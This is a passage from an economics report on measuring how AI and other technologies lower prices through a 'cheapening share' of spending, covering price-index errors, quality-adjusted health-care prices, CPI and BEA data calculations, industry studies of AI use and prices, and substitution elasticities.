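If survivors' share falls from 100% to 98.5% in a year and σ is 4, missing growth is 0.015 / (4 − 1), or 0.5%. Aghion and colleagues found that missing growth in the United States averaged about half a percentage point a year from 1983 to 2013 and came mostly from hotels and restaurants, with little from manufacturing. This error also lowers the cheapening share, but half a point a year is rarely enough to move a hotel or restaurant past a cutoff.

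### Whether the errors have grown

A constant error makes the level of a statistic wrong but leaves its trend roughly right. If official real growth is always one point too low, a measured slowdown from 3% to 1.5% is still a slowdown of 1.5 points. A growing overstatement of price growth lowers the cheapening share, just as raising the cutoff would. In the five-sector example, if the overstatement grew from 1.1 to 2.2 points, the measured fall in electronics prices would shrink from 10.9% to 9.8%. The share at a 10% cutoff would then drop from 20% to 5%, even though electronics prices were really falling as fast as before. Better statistics can raise the share, because a sector can pass the cutoff when the BLS adopts a hedonic index for it. Analysts should therefore check for changes of method before attributing a rise in the share to technology.

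Economists have argued about growing errors mainly because US labour productivity growth slowed. It fell from about 2.8% a year between 1995 and 2004 to 1.3% a year over the following decade, even as smartphones, search engines and social media spread. One explanation is that productivity kept growing quickly but the statistics stopped capturing it.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) tested this by correcting US productivity figures for known errors in the prices of computers, communications equipment and software, and making rougher adjustments for internet access, online shopping, globalisation and fracking. The corrections raised productivity growth after 2004 but raised it more between 1995 and 2004, so the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004 became slightly larger. Errors in some hardware prices had grown, but they affected total output less because the United States was making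 less of that hardware at home.

That last step holds for GDP but not for consumer spending. Households buy imported electronics, which are not part of US output, so a growing error in the prices of these goods can still lower a cheapening share based on consumer spending.

In 2017 Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, calculated how much output the official statistics would have to be missing for mismeasurement to explain the productivity slowdown. Without the slowdown, US output would have been at least $3 trillion a year higher by 2015, or roughly $9,000 a person. Published estimates of what people gain from internet technology fell far short of that. Moulton cites an estimate of more than $100 billion for free services such as Google, Facebook and Wikipedia. If the industries that make and supply digital technology accounted for even a modest part of the missing output,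 their true growth must have been several times the official figures. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used more digital technology.

Syverson also considered whether companies were paying workers to produce things they then gave away. National income would then exceed measured output, because income would include the wages but output wouldn't include the free products. Measured income had been higher than measured output since 2004, on average, but the trend began before productivity slowed.

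The other side has some strong evidence that the errors are large. In *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income and Productivity*, Feldstein (2017) argued that official statistics understate growth, calling them "at best a lower bound". Moulton reports that Mark Bils, using the BLS's own price records, found a quality error of 2 points a year for durable goods, about twice the commission's estimate. But both arguments concern the size of the error, and an error that was just as large before 2004 can't explain the slowdown.

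Errors could have grown because people now spend more on things that are hard to measure. Health care rose from 5% of US GDP in the 1960s to 17% in 2023. If statisticians understated its growth by 1.5 percentage points a year throughout, the resulting error in GDP growth would have risen from 0.08 points to 0.26. That increase of 0.18 points over six decades is much too small to account for a slowdown of 1.5 points in a single decade.

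A stronger case for growing errors involves the retraining and reorganisation that firms pay for when they adopt a new technology. Statisticians mostly don't count this investment as output, so measured productivity is too low while firms are investing and too high later, when the investment raises output. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve. In the Centre for the Study of Living Standards' *International Productivity Monitor* (2026), Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues estimate that official figures may understate US TFP growth by up to 1.6 percentage points a year because of it, about as much as the whole slowdown in labour productivity. They find much smaller effects in Europe and Japan, where productivity also slowed.

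The evidence therefore suggests that the error is large and fairly steady. Moulton reviewed two decades of changes at the statistical agencies and saw no sign that the overall error had worsened since 1996. The J-curve could still make TFP a misleading measure of AI's progress over the next few years. It would affect the cheapening share much less, because the prices customers pay don't depend on which spending statisticians count as investment.

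### Services that look stagnant by construction

Statisticians have no price to measure for much of the public sector, because nobody buys a year of policing or a place in a state school. They usually value the output at what it costs to produce. If they also measure its quantity by the staff and materials that go into it, measured output grows at the same rate as inputs, so measured productivity growth is always zero.

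Suppose a tax office employs 100 people at $50,000 each and processes a million returns a year. AI then lets 50 people process the same million returns just as well. Spending falls from $5 million to $2.5 million, and the cost of a return falls from $5 to $2.50. A statistician who measures output by staff numbers records half as much output at an unchanged price, and so misses the 50% fall in the true price relative to wages.

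Under this method the price follows input costs, which are mostly wages, so it hardly changes relative to wages. The service can get cheaper in the statistics only if a purchased input gets cheaper. If software is 10% of the tax office's costs and software prices fall 40% relative to wages, the official price of the office's work falls 4%. Input-based measurement lowers the cheapening share wherever productivity in public services is rising. It also hides declines in quality, because the official price would be the same if the 50 remaining staff made twice as many mistakes.

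Education has this problem in both the national accounts and the CPI. The accounts value state schools largely by what they spend, and the CPI tracks college tuition with no listed adjustment for quality. If an AI tutor helped students learn twice as much from the same lessons, neither figure would change. Coyle and Poquiz note that efforts to measure quality in schools and health services have mostly counted outputs, such as the number of people taught or treated, while the benefit of AI is likely to be better results.

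These sectors cannot provide evidence either way, so an analyst should not present them as evidence of stagnation. One solution is to report them as a separate, unmeasured share of spending. If a statistician in the five-sector example had no reliable prices for health and education, which are 35% of spending, the cheapening share at a 10% cutoff would be between 20% and 55%.

### Pricing the treatment of a disease

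Official price indexes for health care track the prices of particular services, such as a day in hospital or a visit to a doctor. If doctors start treating a condition in a clinic instead of a hospital, patients and insurers save money, but the index shows no saving because the price of each service has not changed. The index also does not measure whether the treatment works. The Boskin Commission cited a study of cataract surgery in which an index built like the CPI rose ninefold between 1969 and 1993, while the researchers' preferred index rose only threefold.

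David Cutler and co-authors proposed treating a patient's recovery as the product. They studied heart attacks from 1983 to 1994. An index of the inputs to treatment, similar to the CPI, rose 3.3% a year. An index that also counted the value of the extra life that newer treatments gave patients fell 1.1% a year. The calculation is:

P = (Sₜ − V × ΔH) / S₀

Here S₀ and Sₜ are the costs of treating a patient in the first and last periods, ΔH is the extra health the newer treatment produces, and V is the dollar value of one unit of health. Researchers usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of life in perfect health.

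The hepatitis C drug Sovaldi, for example, cost about $105,500 when it came out in 2014, 30% more than the older treatment, interferon, which cost $81,200. But Sovaldi gave patients an average of 9.4 quality-adjusted life years instead of 8.28. If a year is worth only $50,000, the additional 1.12 years are worth $56,000. Subtracting that from Sovaldi's price leaves a quality-adjusted price of $49,500, which is 39% less than interferon cost.

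Dividing the cost by the number of years gained seems simpler but gives implausible answers. Suppose a patient with high cholesterol could once expect to live ten years on a $1,000 treatment and can now expect fifteen years on a $2,000 one. The cost per year has risen by a third. That would be the right measure of inflation only if all five extra years together were worth about $670.

Cutler's formula has the opposite weakness. At $100,000 a year, the five extra years are worth $500,000, far more than either treatment costs, so the price index becomes negative. Some researchers avoid this by adding the value of the health gain to the old price instead of subtracting it from the new one. For Sovaldi, that gives 105,500 / (81,200 + 56,000), a fall of 23% instead of 39%, and both falls exceed a 20% cutoff.

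Ackley, Dunn and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the whole US health sector from 2000 to 2019. They used an experimental Bureau of Economic Analysis account that divides health spending among about 260 medical conditions and tracks the yearly cost of treating each one. At the health spending patterns of 2000, an American would use $513,000 of care over a lifetime. Higher treatment costs raised that to $673,000 by 2019, and life expectancy rose by two years. The simplest version of the calculation attributes both years to medicine and values each at $100,000, so the price index is (673 − 200) / 513 = 0.92, a fall of 0.42% a year relative to general inflation.

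Their preferred version reduces the gain by 30% because people may spend the extra years in poor health. It then raises the result by 30% because medicine had to offset the harm that obesity and drug abuse were doing to the population's health. It also changes the value of an extra year to $150,000.

| US health care prices, 2000–2019 | Annual change relative to general inflation |
|---|---|
| Official index for consumer spending on health | +0.45% |
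| Cost of treating a condition, quality ignored | +1.4% |
| Quality-adjusted, simplest version | −0.42% |
| Quality-adjusted, preferred version | −1.29% |
| Quality-adjusted, range of all versions | +0.2% to −7.6% |

Measuring the price of treating a whole condition, without adjusting for quality, made health care look more expensive because doctors had adopted costlier treatments. The result reversed only when the estimate included the value of longer lives. In the preferred version, health care productivity grew 1.69% a year, compared with 0.16% in the official statistics.

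If wages grow 1–2% a year faster than prices, the preferred index falls by 2.3–3.2% a year relative to wages, and the official one by 0.5–1.5%. Health care is therefore close to a 3% cutoff, and because it makes up 17% of GDP, the cheapening share at that cutoff could change by 17 points depending on what an analyst thinks a year of life is worth. A 10% cutoff is much less sensitive to that judgment, because even the most favourable version, which falls by 7.6% a year relative to general prices, falls by less than 10% relative to wages.

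Some treatments improved far more quickly than the average and others not at all, so dividing health care by condition would give a better answer than treating it as one sector. Progress in treating a condition can also take years to lower its quality-adjusted price. Ackley and colleagues describe a study of 13 conditions in which many treatments were still under patent and quality-adjusted prices did not always fall. Its researchers projected that prices would fall substantially for 12 of the 13 once the patents expired.

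This method is open to dispute, partly because no market sets the value of a year of life and estimates vary widely. Life expectancy depends on diet, smoking and housing as well as medicine, and the 30% adjustments are informed guesses. The index also measures how much better off patients are, whereas national accounts are meant to measure what producers supply. But a hedonic index is no alternative, because patients seldom pay the full price of treatment and so their choices reveal little about what it is worth to them.

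### What AI adds

AI will worsen several of these errors and introduce others. The most familiar is that free services have no weight in the cheapening share. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures for May 2025 in which about 15.5 million of OpenAI's roughly 400 million weekly users subscribed to its standard paid service and the rest, over 96%, paid nothing. Statisticians could value the free service at what it costs to provide or at the price of the paid version. Leaving it out lowers the cheapening share if AI prices are falling faster than the cutoff.

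Adding free services back risks double counting. Advertising pays for many of them, as it used to pay for newspapers and television. Moulton describes work by Leonard Nakamura and colleagues, who counted the resources that went into free digital services and found that a decline in advertising-funded print media offset much of the increase.

A second problem arises when AI lets people do for themselves what they used to buy. Suppose a family stops paying a tax preparer $200 and completes its return with a free chatbot. The $200 disappears from spending on tax preparation. The preparer's remaining customers probably have more complicated returns and pay the same fees as before, so the official price doesn't fall. The statistics show a shrinking industry with flat prices, even though the family's cost has fallen from $200 to nothing. This lowers the cheapening share. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf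 would object that this isn't an error in GDP, because the family now produces the return in its own unpaid time, which GDP excludes by design. That is correct accounting, but it means a share of spending can't show everything AI has changed.

Companies can bring work in-house in the same way. A manufacturer that drafts its own contracts with AI buys less from its law firm. The price index for legal services covers only the work that law firms still sell, so the saving appears, if at all, as slightly lower costs and perhaps lower prices for the manufacturer's products. If the cutoff is high, those products won't count as transformed, and the share is again too low. Coyle and Poquiz warn that some improvements could reduce measured output. If a chatbot resolves a medical worry that would once have required an appointment, the patient may be just as well off, but the accounts include one fewer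 appointment.

Customised products are hard to track because a price index compares the price of the same item in two periods. An AI system can write a different lesson for every pupil or a different song for every advertisement, and none of them will be on sale next year. The direction of the error depends on how the statistician defines the product. If it is a monthly subscription at a fixed price, improvements in the lessons go unrecorded and the share is too low. If it is a song, and the statistician counts one that costs almost nothing to generate as equal to one by an established musician, the price of songs appears to collapse and the share is too high.

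Personalised prices have similarly uncertain effects. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of an airline that sets fares based on each customer's browsing history, so there is no single fare for the statistician to record. If the airline gives most customers discounts that the index misses, the share is too low. If the statistician's test purchases get the discounts and ordinary customers pay more, the share is too high.

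AI can also make a service worse without anyone recording it. Suppose a bookkeeping firm replaces most of its staff with software and cuts its fees by 15% relative to wages, but clients now spend time correcting mistakes, which costs them the equivalent of 8% of the old fee. The true price has fallen only 7%. The official index would probably record the full 15%, because the CPI lists no quality adjustment for similar services such as tax preparation and legal services. Bookkeeping would then wrongly pass a 10% cutoff, making the cheapening share too high.

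Unnoticed deterioration in quality is the most serious of the errors that raise the share, because firms have a reason to cause it. Replacing staff with software lowers costs at once, but customers may take months to discover the mistakes. The Boskin Commission considered a similar case in the 1990s, when American health insurers were restricting patients' access to care, and judged that medical advances had outweighed the loss. An analyst studying AI who sees a service's price fall quickly should check its quality, using evidence such as error rates, complaints, waiting times and how often a person has to redo the work.

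## Running the measure on official price data

Calculating the cheapening share for the United States requires each good's share of spending and its price change. Official statistics supply both, but each set of tables covers different spending.

| Data | Spending covered | Source of the share | Source of the price change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI by detailed category | What households pay themselves | "Relative importance" column | Twelve-month change |
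| BEA consumer spending by type of product | Household spending, plus medical care that employers and government pay for | Category's spending divided by the total | Category's price index |
| BEA GDP by industry | Everything produced in the country | Industry's value added divided by GDP | Industry's price index |
| BEA-BLS production account | The same, with each industry's inputs | Current-dollar values | Current-dollar values divided by a quantity index |

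The CPI table is the quickest to use because it lists the shares and price changes side by side. The BEA's consumer spending tables cover more, mainly in medical care. In April 2026 the BEA (2026) stopped issuing PDF and Excel tables with its monthly release on consumer spending and now sends users to its online Interactive Data Tables.

Using the production account takes one extra step, which is to calculate the price change from sales and quantity. If an industry's sales rise from $100 billion to $110 billion while its quantity index rises from 100 to 125, its price changes by 1.10 / 1.25 − 1, a fall of 12%.

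With the CPI, the analyst should use the most detailed categories that have a weight and count each one once. Telephone hardware is part of "information technology commodities", which is part of "education and communication commodities", so adding up all three would count phones three times. Smartphones have their own price index but no weight, so the analyst has to use telephone hardware instead. For a three-year window, the analyst divides the latest price index by its value three years earlier, takes the cube root, and divides the result by wage growth calculated the same way.

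The latest CPI release, BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026) for October 2026, leaves the twelve-month change blank for most goods because the BLS collected no survey data in October 2025, when government funding had lapsed. September's release, BLS's *Consumer Price Index News Release* (2026), is the last one before the gap, so anyone updating the figures below should start there.

### The share in July 2026

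The shares in the next table were calculated for this report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' detailed CPI table for July 2026. The calculation assumes that wages rose 3.5% over the year, close to the 3.4% rise in consumer prices. A price passes a cutoff of a 10% fall relative to wages if it fell by more than about 6.9% in dollars, because 0.90 × 1.035 ≈ 0.931. The calculation leaves out flour, cereals, rice and bread, which make up 0.6% of the index, and a few categories with no published price change, such as legal services.

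| Cutoff | Cheapening share | Categories that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | Eggs |
| 15% | 0.1% | Eggs |
| 10% | 1.3% | Eggs, telephone hardware, health insurance |
| 5% | 11.2% | Those three, plus used vehicles, motor insurance, mobile phone service, prescription drugs and 15 smaller categories |
| 3% | 14.4% | All of the above, plus 18 more, of which the largest is club memberships |

Of the three categories that pass the 10% cutoff, only telephone hardware, whose price fell 11.8%, seems to reflect improving technology. Egg prices fell 25.7%, but they had been unusually high in 2025 after bird flu killed many laying hens. Health insurance fell 8.0%, but the CPI measures only the part of the premium that insurers keep after paying claims, so the index can fall when claims grow faster than premiums. Without eggs and health insurance, the share at a 10% cutoff is 0.4%.

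By contrast, prices rose in the categories closest to AI, by 3.9% for computers and related equipment and 21.2% for computer software. Together they make up only 0.3% of the index, so even a collapse in their prices would barely have changed the share.

The share at a 10% cutoff is the same whether wages rose 3% or 4%. At a 3% cutoff, the share is 14.4% if wages rose 3% and 19.0% if they rose 4%, mainly because new vehicles, which are 3.8% of the index and rose 0.5% in price, meet the cutoff only if wages rose 4%.

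Sampling error also matters near a cutoff. *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (BLS, 2026) lists a standard error for each category's twelve-month change, and for telephone hardware it is 2.17 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of −11.8% gives a range of −7.5% to −16.1%, or a fall of 11% to 19% relative to wages. Phones therefore pass a 10% cutoff, though only narrowly at the low end of the range, and we can't tell from the data whether they pass a 15% cutoff.

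One-year figures can also reverse quickly. The price of mobile phone service fell 3.6% in the year to July 2026, enough to pass a 5% cutoff, but rose 3.0% in the year to October. That change alone lowers the share at that cutoff by about 1.3 percentage points.

A careful analyst would also report which services the CPI doesn't adjust for quality. If medical services and tuition are treated as unmeasured, the July share at a 10% cutoff is between 1.3% and 9.9%.

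### Longer trends

Some CPI categories start from an index of 100 in December 1997, so their long-run price changes are easy to calculate. This report also calculates the annual rates below from the July table.

| Category | Share of the CPI, June 2026 | Annual price change, December 1997 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and information processing | 3.1% | −1.4% |
| New and used vehicles | 7.0% | +0.8% |
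| Recreation | 5.1% | +1.3% |
| Education | 2.5% | +4.1% |

Consumer prices as a whole rose about 2.6% a year over the same period. Information and information processing, which includes phones, phone service, internet access and computers, therefore got about 3.8% cheaper each year relative to other goods. This category passes a 3% cutoff but none of the higher cutoffs in common use. Prices for some of its parts, such as computers, fell much faster than the average, which mostly reflects phone and internet service.

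Fast improvers are easier to identify in the industry data. The BEA (2026) reports that from 1997 to 2024 the computer and electronic products industry made up only about 1.5% of value added but contributed 0.169 of the 0.65 percentage points of annual US TFP growth, or over a quarter. Dividing 0.169 by 1.5% gives productivity growth of about 11% a year per unit of value added, so the price of the industry's value added fell by about 11% a year relative to the prices it paid for labour and capital. On this rough calculation, the industry narrowly passes a 10% cutoff, and the cheapening share by value added averaged about 1.5%.

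Most of that fall came early. Atalay and colleagues found that the industry's productivity growth slowed to 1.2% a year in 2009–2023, far below the cutoff. Manufacturing as a whole added 0.25 percentage points a year to TFP growth between 1997 and 2021 but subtracted 0.05 points a year between 2021 and 2024. With a 10% cutoff, official industry data would probably put the current share close to zero, though they may miss some of the improvement in chips and computers.

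### AI use and industry prices

The closest study to this measure is a BEA working paper by Highfill and Samuels, which tests whether prices rose more slowly in industries that use more AI. It covers 61 private industries from 1997 to 2023 and treats 2022 as the first year AI could have had an effect.

To decide which industries use AI heavily, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) ranks 19 sectors by the share of firms that told Census Bureau surveys they used AI. The top quarter in 2022 was information, real estate and rental, professional services, company management, and education. These sectors contain 11 of the 61 industries.

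For each industry, Highfill and Samuels split growth in the output price into the contributions of input prices, each weighted by its share of costs, and of TFP growth, which lowers the price. They divide all of the industry's revenue among its inputs, so unusually high profit appears as a higher price of capital.

The next table combines the average contributions from the price paper with the TFP figures from the companion paper. All figures are in percentage points per year.

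| | AI-intensive, 1998–2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Other industries, 1998–2021 | Other industries, 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 0.28 | 2.22 | 0.49 | 1.45 |
| Labour | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1.86 |
| Energy, materials and services | 0.62 | 1.13 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| TFP growth (subtracted) | 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.47 | −0.41 |
| Output price | 1.20 | 2.28 | 2.22 | 5.58 |

In 2022 and 2023, output prices rose 2.3% a year in AI-intensive industries and 5.6% a year in the others. This 3.3-point gap overstates any effect of AI, because prices in the AI-intensive industries had already been rising a point a year more slowly. Highfill and Samuels therefore use a difference-in-differences model, which compares how much price growth changed in each group. Price growth rose by 1.08 points in the AI-intensive industries and by 3.36 points in the others. The difference of −2.28 points matches the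 model's estimate, which has a standard error of 0.58.

The table also shows that TFP accounts for 2.1 points of the 2.3-point difference. Slower growth in the price of labour lowered the AI-intensive industries' price growth by about 1.1 points relative to the rest, but faster growth in the price of capital raised it by about 1.0. The effects of energy, materials and services roughly cancelled out.

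Labour's share of costs also fell by 1.1 points a year in AI-intensive industries relative to the others, with declines for both graduates and non-graduates. Capital's share rose by 0.8 points and that of materials by 0.5. These are year-to-year changes. When Highfill and Samuels compared the levels of the shares, they found no significant link between AI use and the shares of labour or capital.

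Highfill and Samuels say their results "neither confirm this economic mechanism, nor causality". They mention that firms facing high AI costs may instead be temporarily underpaying workers and promising them better wages later. In that case, prices would rise faster once wages caught up.

### How much the result can support

Few firms were using AI in the years that the study treats as the AI period. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In the Census surveys, 5.2% of firms reported using AI in 2022 and 4.4% in 2023, and Highfill and Samuels counted firms that had only tested it. A sector could reach the top quarter for AI use with just 7.1% of its firms. If firms that used AI produced 10% of an industry's output, and other firms' prices didn't respond, the AI users would have had to hold their price growth 23 points a year below everyone else's to lower the industry average by 2.3 points. Large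 firms adopt AI more often, so the true share of output may be higher, but an effect of that size is still hard to believe.

Inflation is a more likely cause than AI. Price growth in the AI-intensive industries nearly doubled, from 1.2% to 2.3%. The model finds an effect because prices elsewhere sped up far more, in two years when energy and goods prices were surging. Before 2022, materials and energy made up 28% of costs in the other industries and 6% in the AI-intensive ones. The model assumes that a shock to the whole economy affects both groups equally, which is doubtful when their costs are so different. Direct purchases of energy and materials explain only about 0.2 points of the gap, but a shortage can also raise profits and disrupt production, which shows up in the other rows of the table. Running the same model on an earlier surge in commodity prices, such as that of 2005–2008, would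 be a good test. If publishers and law firms also had slower price growth than other industries then, AI couldn't have caused it.

The results also depend on which industries count as AI-intensive. When Highfill and Samuels defined AI intensity by use in 2018 instead of 2022, finance replaced education in the top group. The price difference remained, at 2.4 points, but the TFP difference fell from 2.1 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant. A price difference without a clear productivity difference is poor evidence that AI made production more efficient.

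Each industry counts equally in the averages, so film and sound recording has the same influence as real estate, which is many times larger. Equal weighting is reasonable for finding early signs of change, but it means the 2.3-point figure can't go into an estimate of economy-wide inflation. Only five sectors make up the AI-intensive group, so a single event in one of them, such as a change in the housing market, could move the estimate substantially. The group includes companies that make AI as well as those that use it.

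### Later evidence

The BEA extended the production account to 2024 in April 2026 but did not repeat the price study. Its article reports that nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries had faster TFP growth than the economy as a whole between 2021 and 2024. It does not claim that AI was the cause, and it warns that the figure for real estate may be unreliable because the industry includes the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. Total TFP grew 0.60% a year in that period, slightly slower than the 0.66% a year before it.

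Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), two economists at the Kansas City Fed, found in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that labour productivity has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, and that a small set of industries produced most of the gains. Industries that adopted more AI had faster productivity growth, but adoption explained little of the shift in overall productivity.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, Abo-Zaid (2026) found the opposite of Highfill and Samuels on prices. Abo-Zaid classified industries by how much of their work consists of analysis, information processing and reasoning, the tasks most exposed to AI. After late 2022, producer prices rose about 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year faster in the more exposed industries. Abo-Zaid also estimates that AI added nearly 0.2 percentage points a year to US inflation between 2007 and 2025, through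 spending on data centres and other inputs. That estimate rests on a correlation between an index of AI activity and inflation, and other changes over those years could also have affected inflation.

The two studies measure different things. An industry can use little AI even if AI could do much of its work, and producer price indexes differ from the price of an industry's whole output. But if AI were already having a large and consistent effect on prices, their results should at least have the same sign. Neither study is strong enough to justify adding AI-using industries to the cheapening share or removing them.

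### False alarms

A price can fall past the cutoff even when nobody has found a better way to make the product. Each common cause of such a fall shows up in other data.

**Cheap imports.** A stronger dollar, a tariff cut or moving production to a country with lower wages can make imported goods cheaper. In July 2026 household linens were down 5.7% over the year, and clocks, lamps and ornaments were down 4.5%. The analyst should compare the retail price with import prices and the exchange rate. If an imported lamp costs the same as before in its maker's currency, its retail price fell because of the exchange rate or costs after it reached the border. If the price in the maker's currency has fallen relative to wages where the lamp is made, productivity there has probably risen. The analyst should still count that fall in the cheapening share, but as progress abroad.

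Swings in commodity prices can raise the share without any change in technology. Gasoline rose 24.6% in the year to July 2026. If it returned to its old price over the following year, it would fall by about 20%, or more than 22% relative to wages. Because gasoline is 3.9% of the CPI, the share at a 10% cutoff would jump from 1.3% to 5.2%. Using a longer window removes most such cases. Another test is whether the price has reached a new low relative to wages. Improving technology keeps pushing prices to new lows, while commodity prices usually return to earlier levels.

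**Shrinking margins.** Motor insurance makes up 2.6% of the CPI, and its price fell 4.5% in the year to July 2026. Insurers may have become more efficient, they may have cut their margins to win customers, or drivers may have made fewer claims. Company accounts can separate these explanations. If insurers' administrative cost per policy hasn't fallen, efficiency isn't the cause. In industry data, if capital's share of income shrinks while prices fall, that is a sign that margins are narrowing.

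**Subsidised launch prices.** A new company may charge less than its costs to attract customers. Suppose a tutoring service launches at $10 an hour when the established price is $20, then raises its price to $20 two years later. A one-year window that includes the launch may show a 50% price fall, while a three-year window shows none. The analyst should check whether prices rise for existing customers and whether the company makes a gross profit on each sale. For AI models, a useful comparison is what competing firms charge to run the same open-weight model, since none of them has much room to sell at a loss for long.

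### False negatives

The opposite error occurs when production has changed a great deal but the price has not fallen past the cutoff.

**Gains kept as profit.** When a firm keeps its savings instead of cutting its price, its labour share should fall and its capital share should rise. Highfill and Samuels' data show a similar pattern in AI-intensive industries in 2022 and 2023, when labour's share of costs fell by 0.9 points a year and capital's rose by the same amount. Either higher profits or higher spending on equipment could explain this, so the analyst also needs investment figures. Prices may fall later if competitors adopt the same technology.

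**Regulated prices.** Regulators often set prices for water, electricity and similar services based on past costs, so savings reach customers only after the next review. Water and sewerage charges rose 5.0% in the year to July 2026, and electricity prices rose 4.2%. Neither figure measures the change in the cost of reading meters, answering customers or planning repairs. The analyst can instead use the costs a utility reports to its regulator, divided by the number of customers or the quantity supplied.

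**AI costs passed on.** AI requires chips, electricity and software, and sellers may charge more for them when demand is high. Suppose a law firm cuts its staff cost per contract from $700 to $550 but spends $120 more on AI. With $300 of other costs, the total falls from $1,000 to $970, or 3%, although staff costs have fallen by more than a fifth. Abo-Zaid adds that AI can help firms set prices closer to what each customer will pay, which would raise margins as costs fall. To check for these effects, analysts can track labour cost per unit and AI spending separately. If labour cost per unit is falling fast while AI spending rises, the work has changed even though the price hasn't, and the price may start to fall once the AI inputs get cheaper.

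## Why the share can fall as a technology spreads

The cheapening share can fall even when price indexes capture every improvement, because people may spend less on things that have become cheap. If the price of translation kept halving and buyers kept responding as weakly as those who wanted only 14 pages, translation would add almost nothing to the cheapening share, even if machines were doing nearly all the translating.

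### How a price change moves spending

How spending responds to a price change depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between whole categories of goods. If a good's price falls 1% relative to other prices, people buy about σ% more of it relative to other goods. Spending is price times quantity, so with σ = 0.5, a 10% price cut raises purchases by about 5% and lowers spending by about 5%. Spending stays the same if σ = 1 and rises if σ is above 1.

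If σ is the same at every price and for every pair of goods, good i's share of spending is:

sᵢ = ωᵢ × (pᵢ / P)^(1 − σ), where P = [Σ ωⱼ pⱼ^(1 − σ)]^(1/(1 − σ))

Here ωᵢ is the good's share in a base year, pᵢ is its price as a fraction of its base-year price, and P is the price index for all goods. When σ is below 1, the exponent is positive, so a lower relative price means a smaller share. Economists call such goods gross complements.

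Suppose a sector has 20% of spending and its price falls 30% a year for ten years, while the rest of the economy stands still. Wages and total spending stay the same. After ten years the sector's price is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8% of its starting level. With σ = 0.5, the calculation runs as follows:

- The sector's term in the index is 0.2 × √0.028 = 0.034, and everything else contributes 0.8, for a total of 0.834.
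- The sector's share of spending is 0.034 / 0.834 = 4%.
- The price index is 0.834² = 0.695, so the same spending buys 1 / 0.695 = 1.44 times as much as before.

| σ | Sector's share after ten years | Quantity bought from the sector | Quantity of everything else | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 7 times as much | up 20% | up 44% |
| 1 | 20% | 35 times as much | unchanged | doubles |
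| 2 | 90% | 159 times as much | down 87% | 7.9 times as much |

All three rows assume the same technology. At a 20% cutoff, the cheapening share ends at 4%, 20% or 90%, depending only on how buyers respond. In the first row, the improving sector needs fewer workers, so some leave and produce more of everything else. Real output grows 6.9% in the first year but only 1.6% in the tenth, although the sector's price falls just as fast in both years.

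### Which elasticity applies

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the same equation for the tasks that make up production. They set σ at 0.5, a value that traces back to an estimate for three broad groups of occupations, and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1.

History offers examples of each kind. Food, discussed below, behaves as if σ were below 1. Light behaves as if it were close to 1, if Tsao is right that the world has long spent a steady share of GDP on it. AI services have so far behaved as if σ were above 1. An analyst can estimate the value from two years of data:

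σ = 1 − (change in log relative spending) / (change in log relative price)

By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, spending on running AI models grew 2.45-fold in 2024 while the price fell 16-fold. If we ignore the much smaller changes in the rest of the economy, the elasticity of substitution between AI and other goods is 1 + ln(2.45) / ln(16), or about 1.3. The true value is probably lower, because many customers were trying AI for the first time and would have spent more that year even at a constant price.

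The elasticity of substitution also changes as a technology matures. When AI bookkeeping is new, it competes with human bookkeepers, a close substitute, so a price cut wins it enough business to raise its share of spending. Once software does nearly all bookkeeping, further price cuts can only draw money from other spending, such as rent or food, which are poor substitutes for bookkeeping. The share may therefore rise for years and then fall, and the fall does not necessarily mean that the technology has stalled.

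### A ceiling on output

When σ is below 1, there is a limit to what a single sector can add. As its price approaches zero, its term in the price index disappears, leaving only the term for everything else. If the sector starts with a share s, the largest possible rise in output is:

maximum output / starting output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

| Starting share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
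| 20% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 3.05 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 3,125 |

Output can rise by at most a factor of 1.56, the product of two factors of 1.25. Once the sector needs no workers, the 20% of the workforce it employed can move elsewhere, and the rest of the economy produces 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as much. Unlimited amounts of the cheap good are worth another factor of 1.25. In the ten-year example, output rises 44%, more than three-quarters of the possible 56%, so later price falls can add little.

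The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With a starting share of 50%, it is 4 if σ is 0.5 and 32 if σ is 0.8, and there is no ceiling if σ is 1 or more. The ceiling stays fixed only if nobody invents new goods and the rest of the economy never improves. If productivity elsewhere grows 1% a year, the ceiling rises 1% a year too.

Under the formula, halving the price of everything doubles output, while making a fifth of the economy completely free raises it by only 56% when σ is 0.5. An analyst who sees some prices collapsing therefore also needs to measure how much of people's spending those prices cover to tell how much richer people are getting.

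### Baumol's cost disease

The argument that slow sectors hold back the rest goes back to the economist William Baumol. *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol 1967) distinguishes activities in which labour is only a means to an end from those in which it is itself the product. Nobody buying an air conditioner cares how many hours went into making it. But parents judge a school partly by the size of its classes, and a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time however good the technology. The usual example, a string quartet, comes from Baumol's work with William Bowen. According to a review of their book *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma*, there is no effective way to raise a quartet's productivity in a concert hall.

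Baumol's model has two sectors that use only labour and pay the same wage. Output per hour grows at a constant rate in the progressive sector and never grows in the stagnant one. If that rate is 2% a year and wages rise just as fast, the cost of each unit of output stays flat in the progressive sector but rises 2% a year without limit in the stagnant one.

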